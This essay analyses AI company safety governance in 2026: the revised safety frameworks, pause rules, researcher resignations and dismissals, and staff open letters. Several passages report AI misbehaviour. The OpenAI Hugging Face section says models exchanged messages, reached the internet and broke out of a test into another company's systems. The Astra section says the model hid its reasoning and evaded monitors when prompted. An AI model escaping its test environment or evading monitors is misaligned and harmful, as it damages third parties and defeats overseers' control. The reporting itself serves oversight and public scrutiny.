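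Anthropic gave several reasons for the new version. Tests had been less decisive than it had hoped, and often could not show whether a model was dangerous or safe. Governments had not turned the companies' voluntary rules into law. The security needed for the most powerful models might be beyond any single company. Kaplan told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic since writing his nearcast, publicly defended the new version.

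The argument about competitors is the strongest of these, and Clymer's plan contains a version of it, in which Magma slows down alone only as a last resort. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026, however, keeping the promise might soon require a sacrifice. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told TIME that the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities. One could accept Anthropic's reasoning and still conclude that such a commitment lasts only until the people who made it change their minds.

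The new wording also changes what staff must show when they argue for a pause. Under the old policy, they had to show that a model had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Now they also have to show that Anthropic is well ahead of its competitors, and colleagues who want to release the model can dispute either point. The second will often be hard to settle because competitors' unreleased models are secret.

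OpenAI introduced a similar clause ten months earlier. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that this doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking mass persuasion as a catastrophic risk, a change that Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported in its headline.

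### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most serious safety incident happened during an internal test, when nobody was trying to release a model, so none of these release procedures helped. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

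OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a failure to pass on information. In late May one team saw models exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On July 5, after an internal service crashed, other staff opened a security incident, repaired the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response either didn't know what the first team had seen or didn't grasp its significance, and within days the models were online again.

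Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19. OpenAI staff began shutting down the tests, linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and told the public on July 21.

OpenAI improvised much of its response. It deactivated the prototype and stopped its strongest models from running code in its research clusters, then decided case by case which blocked work could restart. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. The formal review that the framework provides for, with that committee and the Safety Advisory Group, would come after the investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry demanded details and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided reporters' questions at a round table on July 23.

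OpenAI already had a written plan for detecting, triaging and escalating such emergencies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described the plan and was published on May 28, around the time that the first team noticed something wrong. After the incident, OpenAI said it was adding clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, "and who can stop a run or approve restarting it". In a divided organization, people are most likely to fight over that last item, which seems to have been unclear until then.

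OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new rule for pausing work on a model. Software now monitors models during training and testing, and pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop a run to those who want to continue it. A person still has to pause the work, so a run could continue if nobody answers the page. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases.

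These measures were a substantial burden on OpenAI. The company paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. This is better evidence than most that a frontier company can slow down on its own initiative. But OpenAI did so after its models had attacked another company and while the whole industry was watching, which fits Allison's picture of organizations that write new procedures after a failure. The signs in May, which only insiders knew about, had not been enough to make it slow down.

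It is also unclear who was left to run the ordinary procedure. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Eight months earlier, the company had been advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). If the Financial Times was right, the people who write the reports now answer to managers who have other responsibilities, and OpenAI could arrange that without changing the framework.

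### The first model rated Critical

Meanwhile, OpenAI was finishing another model, Astra, which had no part in the incident. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

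OpenAI slowed down by expanding its testing and pausing internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, a significant amount of Astra work was still on hold, but some training that met the new requirements was running.

Whether this complied with the framework depends on how one reads it, and two readings are defensible. One is that the instruction didn't apply, because OpenAI had not yet formally rated Astra as Critical. The other is that it did apply, and OpenAI satisfied it by writing the missing standards as it went along. Under either reading, OpenAI decides when the halt begins, writes the standard that ends it, and judges whether it has met that standard.

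On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both the formal rating and the conclusion that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The model came out two days later. OpenAI had spent the four weeks since the first warning on work that probably made Astra safer. In one test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, the previous model, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

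The board had the power to weigh these findings against each other, but the announcement doesn't show whether it did. The announcement presents the judgment that the safeguards were sufficient as something "we believe", without mentioning what the advisory group recommended, who made the final decision, or whether the directors' committee reviewed it.

### Brockman's growing role

The people who decide whether OpenAI releases a model may have changed during 2026 without any change to the framework. In April, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, went on medical leave, and Brockman took over that work. In August he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, who had joined eight months earlier, that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

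A main priority for Dali Rajic, Dresser's successor, is selling OpenAI's models to companies that need to defend themselves against hackers, which OpenAI regards as a critical source of revenue, Fortune (2026) reported. This priority bears directly on release decisions because the ability that earned Astra its Critical rating is also one of the things the sales team most wants to offer. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers. It said that its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended, so someone has to decide how quickly to relax them.

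Altman is still chief executive and makes the final decision unless he designates someone else, which the framework lets him do without telling the public or asking the board. It is unknown whether he has handed any of these decisions to Brockman. If he has, the person who oversees the products also decides whether they are safe enough to sell. Altman has always been in that position, so the danger of mixed motives is not new. But a planner who wants to influence OpenAI's next release needs to know whom to persuade, and can no longer rely on the organization chart to find out.

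### What "we will" commits, and whom

Safety frameworks contain many commitments that begin with "we will" or "we won't", and these bind subordinates most easily. An OpenAI product manager who launches a covered model without a Capabilities Report has broken a rule, and any employee can report it. The same commitment binds the chief executive much more loosely, because the chief executive can accept the remaining risk, decide without the advisory group, or amend the framework. It hardly binds the board at all, because the board "may" reverse a decision but no clause requires it to.

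Customers and the public generally can't sue a company for ignoring its safety framework, because the framework is not a contract. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes, so the fine is unlikely to decide an internal argument. A finding that the company broke the law would hurt more, and a general counsel who warns of one may be a useful ally for the safety staff.

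The law applies to the framework that a company publishes to comply with it, and OpenAI has two frameworks. For California and the European Union it uses the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is stricter in some ways. It counts an incident as severe from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the older *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document repeats the older one's description of Critical hacking ability almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development, which appears only in the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*.

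OpenAI's newer framework is also more precise about who "we" refers to. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the European code. The company's lawyers run the process for changing the framework and present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for its consent. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general gives the foundation's committee the stronger power to halt a release, and the chief executive can't amend that agreement alone. But the committee has to choose to use this power, usually based on reports from the people whose decision it would overrule.

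Some of the most important statements in these documents are expectations or proposals rather than commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on August 18, when Astra was already under suspicion. On September 28, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused that summer. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would make this a rule.

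## Safety researchers who resign or are dismissed

If companies had to document a model's safety before they could continue training it, as OpenAI has proposed, they would depend heavily on the researchers who write the documents. Few other people know how to look for deception or hacking ability in a model. Outsiders are also more likely to trust a reassuring test result when it comes from a researcher with a reputation to lose.

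Safety researchers depend on their colleagues for much of what their work requires. Testing a large model uses chips that other teams want, and managers decide who may see unreleased models and internal records. A worrying result leads to change only if someone with authority acts on it, and under OpenAI's rules that person is usually the chief executive.

A safety team could delay a release by refusing to write its report, but managers could assign the report to someone else. Team members probably have more influence when they threaten to resign and say why in public, though each can resign only once.

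### From Anthropic's founding to the end of Superalignment

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, resigned with a group of colleagues in late 2020 and early 2021, and they founded Anthropic. Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic has presented itself ever since as the more safety-minded company. Its founding gave researchers who disliked OpenAI's direction somewhere else to go, but it also gave OpenAI one of its closest rivals, so each company could now point to the other as a reason to hurry.

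In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. As OpenAI bought more chips, that amount would become a smaller share of the total. If the company's computing power grew fivefold, the team's share would fall to 4%.

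Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He also said that his team had been "struggling for compute" (Lawfare). OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately.

Lawfare's explanation is that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Cyert and March's theory of the firm suggests another explanation, that the company meant to keep its promise of chips to the safety team but had also promised fast growth to people who needed the same chips. Leike's complaint is consistent with both. Either way, whether the promise was kept depended on the team's influence over whoever allocated the chips.

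### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

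Coxon thought that people at OpenAI had not really understood what was at stake. People at Anthropic understood the danger, he wrote, but believed that no rival would be as responsible, and that they therefore had to reach superhuman AI first. This supports what a reader told Kovarik, that many employees accept a risky course because they sincerely think it is the safer one.

Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

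Hirschman thought that exit could greatly reduce complaints within an organization, but in this case one person's exit prompted others to speak up. Hubinger and Marks may have found it easier to speak frankly after a colleague had drawn press attention. Their rank probably helped too, since punishing either of them that week would have hurt Anthropic badly.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI on October 3. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

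In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works now that errors can do so much damage. He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices but were rushing from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

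OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The same week, it cancelled the launch of a newer version of its Astra model because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. The cancellation is good evidence that the tests can stop a product, but it doesn't answer Robinson's main charge, because a company can respect the results of its tests and still leave too little time to do them well.

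If Robinson is right, OpenAI could become much safer by changing how it works, without changing its aims. Coxon's account of Anthropic is harder to act on, because the staff already understand the danger and may see every improvement in safety as another reason their company should win.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI.

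OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work depended on (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 9 it said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

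The company also told reporters that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that an unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with recommendations the three had made. OpenAI did not disclose what information the researchers had mishandled.

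The researchers gave their account in a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They published the letter on October 8. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, discusses each case separately.

Korbak said that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its policies during the work, and that he had made every effort to follow them as they stood. METR could not have trusted the investigation without close communication, and it was his job to provide it. He later wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but had not said which messages were the problem. He received nothing in writing, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

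Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. He said that board members and senior executives knew about the project, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. In his last call with the company, he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

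Wang's case involved an executive's inbox, which she had received access to for recruiting. She said that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own. She said that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

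All three denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique that might make models harder to monitor. They said the article had hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mentioned a rumour about a leaked memo to the board, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

They ended the letter by asking OpenAI for three things. OpenAI should keep Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. It should not make its models any harder to monitor while its safety depends on monitoring them. And it should say publicly that staff may raise concerns, with clear rules on how they may work with outside groups.

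Both sides accept that Korbak and Balesni talked extensively to outsiders and that Wang opened a message that wasn't meant for her, though their public statements suggest less agreement. They disagree about whether this broke the rules, and whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that some were still being written. One could check this by comparing the policies in force that summer with the messages, but OpenAI hasn't published either.

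Even if the researchers did break a rule, OpenAI may have enforced it selectively, so that an engineer on a product team who made the same mistakes would have kept their job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). The memo's agreement with the three requests is only slight evidence against this view, because a company can easily agree with general principles.

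The researchers' explanation fits some of the cases better than others. Contact with METR can't be the whole reason, because the complaint against Wang was about email. OpenAI's explanation covers all three cases, but it would also cover almost any contact with anyone outside the company. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, thought safety researchers shouldn't be free to reveal whatever technical secrets they like. But he said the kind of information mattered a great deal, and OpenAI hadn't said enough about it to justify such a damaging step.

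The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly with outside evaluators, even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher would lose $4 million in shares if dismissed, and believes a frank call with an evaluator carries a 2% chance of dismissal. The researcher's expected loss from the call is $80,000, with no personal benefit to offset it. If OpenAI said exactly what the three had done wrong, the researcher could avoid doing it and still make the call. Without that information, the safest course for the researcher is to make fewer calls.

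### Who is left

When the most worried people leave a company, the average level of worry among its staff falls, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 40% and the other 80 put it at 5%. The average estimate is 12%, but it falls to 5% if those 20 leave.

| Who has left | Researchers remaining | Average estimate | Spread (standard deviation) |
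|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 12% | 14 points |
| Half of the worried group | 90 | 8.9% | 11 points |
| All of the worried group | 80 | 5% | 0 |

In the last row, the company has a single view of the danger, so a planner could reasonably treat it as one agent. But it would be less cautious than the original company and much less cautious than Karnofsky's Magma. Its leaders would hear few objections and might sincerely conclude that they had won the argument.

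One departure can also lead to another. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, and the company dissolved his team, which worked on readiness for highly capable AI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left soon afterwards and named both events among her reasons, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. This resembles Granovetter's threshold model, in which people act once enough others have, applied to resignations instead of petitions.

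Many of the most worried people stay, so real companies have not become as uniform as the last row of the table. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. Hubinger's estimate is higher than most people's, and he still works at Anthropic. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, Anthropic is not steadily losing its worried employees.

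A person's decision to leave may depend less on how dangerous they think AI is than on whether they think staying helps. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but made different choices. If this pattern is common, resignations would leave behind people who disagree about the risk but all believe their company is the right place to work on it. Such a company might respond to alarming evidence by working harder on safety, but rarely by giving up its competitive position.

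Hiring can outweigh all of this in a company that grows quickly. In the example above, if half of the worried group leaves and the company then hires 90 more researchers, 30% of whom are worried, the worried share of the staff comes to 21%, slightly more than before anyone left. Forecasts of a company's opinions should therefore account for the people it recruits as well as the people it loses.

Departures can also make a company less like a single agent, because acting as one requires shared information as well as shared aims. Experienced safety researchers often know whom to call when a warning stalls, as a warning did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. If they leave, or if those who remain become afraid to pass information on, staff may agree more about the company's aims but know less about what is happening inside it.

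### Why counting resignations misleads

OpenAI's safety staff appears to have shrunk quickly in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of highly capable AI and that about 16 remained in August, a loss of almost half. He said that people had not coordinated their departures but had been "individually giving up".

The figure is one former employee's estimate, and it is hard to interpret on its own. OpenAI may have hired new safety researchers that year or moved some to other teams. AI researchers also change jobs often, so the figure should be compared with departures from similar teams outside safety. If those teams also lost 40% of their staff, the safety team's losses would look ordinary.

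Lists of named resignations are a poor guide to how many safety researchers are leaving. Newspapers write about researchers who post a manifesto, but rarely about those who quietly take a job elsewhere. The significance of a list also depends on team size, since five departures are a sixth of a team of 30 but a sixtieth of a team of 300. Reporters are paying more attention to AI safety than they did in 2024, so more headlines may not mean more resignations.

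The people on these lists also left for different reasons. Tech Brew (2026) reported that at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI resigned publicly in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote about crises well beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Coxon resigned over safety, but his job was training models, so his departure did not shrink the safety team.

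Turnover in a particular job is more informative because it doesn't depend on who gets publicity. When Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving, Gizmodo noted the job's high turnover and listed his predecessors in safety leadership, including Leike, Brundage and Andrea Vallone. Their jobs were not identical, and some of them may have left for ordinary reasons. Still, a leader who stays for a year or two has little time to build the alliances that a safety team needs to win an argument over computing power.

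After Robinson's essay appeared, some people online demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold. They suspected that researchers act on their principles only once they are rich. A leaver who still owns shares loses money if the warning is believed, so although the suspicion may be partly right, it hardly shows that the warnings are insincere. If people mostly speak out after they can afford to, there are probably others who share their views and can't yet afford it. Public resignations would then understate how much disagreement remains inside the companies. The non-disparagement terms that some companies have used would also hide disagreement.

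### Whether to leave or stay

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked employees of these companies to leave. He addressed the essay to researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Bengio admitted that for years he had played down the danger because he loved his research, and he asked them to consider whether they were doing the same.

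He accepted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the claim that one company or country has to win because the others would be worse, since he thought none of them was ready to build such AI safely. He also did not expect governments to act in time.

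Bengio also offered an alternative in LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to design AI that won't scheme against people. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and it needed staff. He therefore has an interest in whether researchers leave, though its job openings also answer the objection that they would have nowhere useful to go.

The case for staying is that a company might have only a handful of employees who take the danger seriously, and one of them might get a safeguard adopted just by being there to suggest it, if it takes few resources. Some safety plans are written for a company with about ten such people. If they all followed Bengio's advice and left, the company would keep building the same models with nobody to suggest the safeguard.

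How much a safety researcher adds by staying at a company depends on who would replace them. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw if a safety post is empty, and a 60% chance if a certain researcher holds it. If the replacement would bring the chance to 58%, the researcher adds only two percentage points by staying. If the company would hire someone who avoids conflict and brings it to 52%, the researcher adds eight. A job at an outside evaluator that raised the chance by five points would be better than staying in the first case but worse in the second.

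Bengio would reply that this calculation leaves out the harm. A researcher who makes models more reliable also makes them easier to sell, and a well-known name on a safety report can make the company look more careful than it is. Those effects might be larger than two points, or even eight. Benton described colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they left, but staying might make them part of an enormous harm.

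People who stay also have trouble saying what would change their minds, because the argument Hirschman described, that staying prevents something worse, can justify staying no matter what happens. A researcher could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as the company releasing a model over the safety team's objection, and giving the list to a friend outside the company. The list wouldn't settle whether leaving was right, but it would make it harder for them to keep changing their conditions.

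Bengio's argument seems stronger for people who train models than for people who test them. If many trainers left, progress might slow, because they are hard to replace and the company can't build the next model without them. A company that lost its testers could still build the model but would know less about it. Bengio doesn't draw this distinction, and it isn't always sharp, since a method that makes a model obey its users is useful for both safety and sales.

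Some people leave to check the companies from outside. Brundage thought he could be more effective that way, and Benton left Anthropic to join METR because he believed that politicians would never restrain an industry whose most advanced work they couldn't see. But outside evaluators rely on people inside. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI let METR's researchers see internal records, and Korbak was there to help with the technical details. Benton's plan works better if some of the people Bengio wants to recruit stay at the companies.

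A safety researcher can also leave a company and later return with more authority. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI. He then founded a research nonprofit, ran AI safety at a US government institute, and joined OpenAI's board in 2026, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government arrives within a year, and wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect them from theft. As a director he has a vote, which no safety researcher has, but he still needs researchers inside the company who are willing to tell him what they find.

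## Open letters, petitions and other pressure from staff

Researchers who want to warn a director, a regulator or the public need to know what they can say without losing their jobs or their shares. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and never to reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

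Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Piper found that company documents he had signed gave OpenAI the power to take them. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. Fighting over the terms would have hurt its relations with current staff, who owned the same kind of shares and could see what might happen when they left.

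### From "Right to Warn" to SB 53

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "Right to Warn". They said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising their concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after every other route has failed.

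Platformer complained that the signers called the company reckless but offered few details. The complaint was fair, but the signers could hardly say more, because the agreements covered those details. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. It had dropped the non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared, so the letter didn't cause that change. The last request was the hardest for any company to accept, because it would let employees decide when to disclose a secret.

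That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law a year later and took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects some of the people who work on them.

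The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't stop them from reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, and can't punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. If a court finds that a report contributed to an employee's dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell their directors every quarter what they learn from it.

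SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator. If a tester believed that a deceptive model could cause a catastrophe, the law would protect them for telling the attorney general but not for telling METR. A product engineer who noticed the same thing would have to rely on an older California law, which protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected crime or violation. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act.

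### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The staff campaigns of 2026 depended less on these laws, because they mostly concerned decisions that were public. The first began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and in late February employees of both companies signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "put aside their differences" and refuse the same two uses.

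The letter's organizers worked for neither Google nor OpenAI and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. About half of the signers withheld their names. Early on, The Decoder counted 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* put the count at 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI by February 28. The total eventually reached nearly 900.

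Staff at rival companies signed together because they thought the government was trying to make each company give in for fear that the other would. A company that refuses alone may lose a contract without preventing the work. In 2018, for example, objections from Google's staff helped persuade the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage for the military. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). A joint refusal might have worked better, but the signers had no way to hold either company to one.

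At first Altman seemed to agree with them. On Friday, February 27, he told employees in a memo that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. That afternoon he told a staff meeting that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging, and OpenAI struck the deal within hours (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Employees who wanted to object had almost no time to organize.

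OpenAI maintained that the deal respected its limits, but to Nolan the company seemed to have accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected. People inside and outside the company criticized the deal. Altman went back to the Pentagon, and on March 2 OpenAI announced new language. The new language, described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), rules out domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons", including through personal data that the government buys commercially. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

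The deal went ahead, but this pressure probably improved it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agreement had looked shaky unless the two sides addressed concerns about surveillance. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to staff, because customers and commentators were complaining at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new language a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons, which were half of what the signers had asked for. Some OpenAI employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and tell them what it allowed.

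At a meeting on March 3, Altman told staff that rushing the deal had been a "mistake", according to the television station KQ2. But he also said that OpenAI doesn't get to judge particular military operations, telling them, "You don't get to weigh in on that," as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. Other employees were annoyed that outsiders were treating Anthropic as a hero even though it had worked with the Pentagon for years.

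Doubts about the wording continued. The Intercept (2026) argued that the company's muddled explanations had raised more questions about how far it would go for the government. In July, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to AI companies quoting an expert who said the government could "drive a truck through" the contract's qualifications.

At Google, more than 100 AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, to ask for the same limits. Dean was already sympathetic, and in March he joined more than 30 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government. But Dean's support did not settle Google's policy. In April, more than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from Google DeepMind, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work.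 They argued that harmful uses could occur on a secret network without anyone at Google knowing. According to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, Google was reportedly close to signing a deal without Anthropic's protections at the time.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its only request is that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions that would let people control how fast automated AI research advances. The signers asked for the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now.

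The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on July 28 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The count on the statement's website later reached 1,171, and it was 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* the day after the launch.

Mowshowitz also published signing rates that Andrew Trask had worked out on the evening of July 28.

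| Company | Rate | Signers | Headcount from LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These rates are rough. LinkedIn's headcounts are based on who lists the company as their employer, so they include some people who have left and miss others who never made a profile. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which may have counted some people twice. akrolsmir's copy has slightly fewer signers (533, 330 and 191), which would lower the first two rates to 9.6% and 3.2%.

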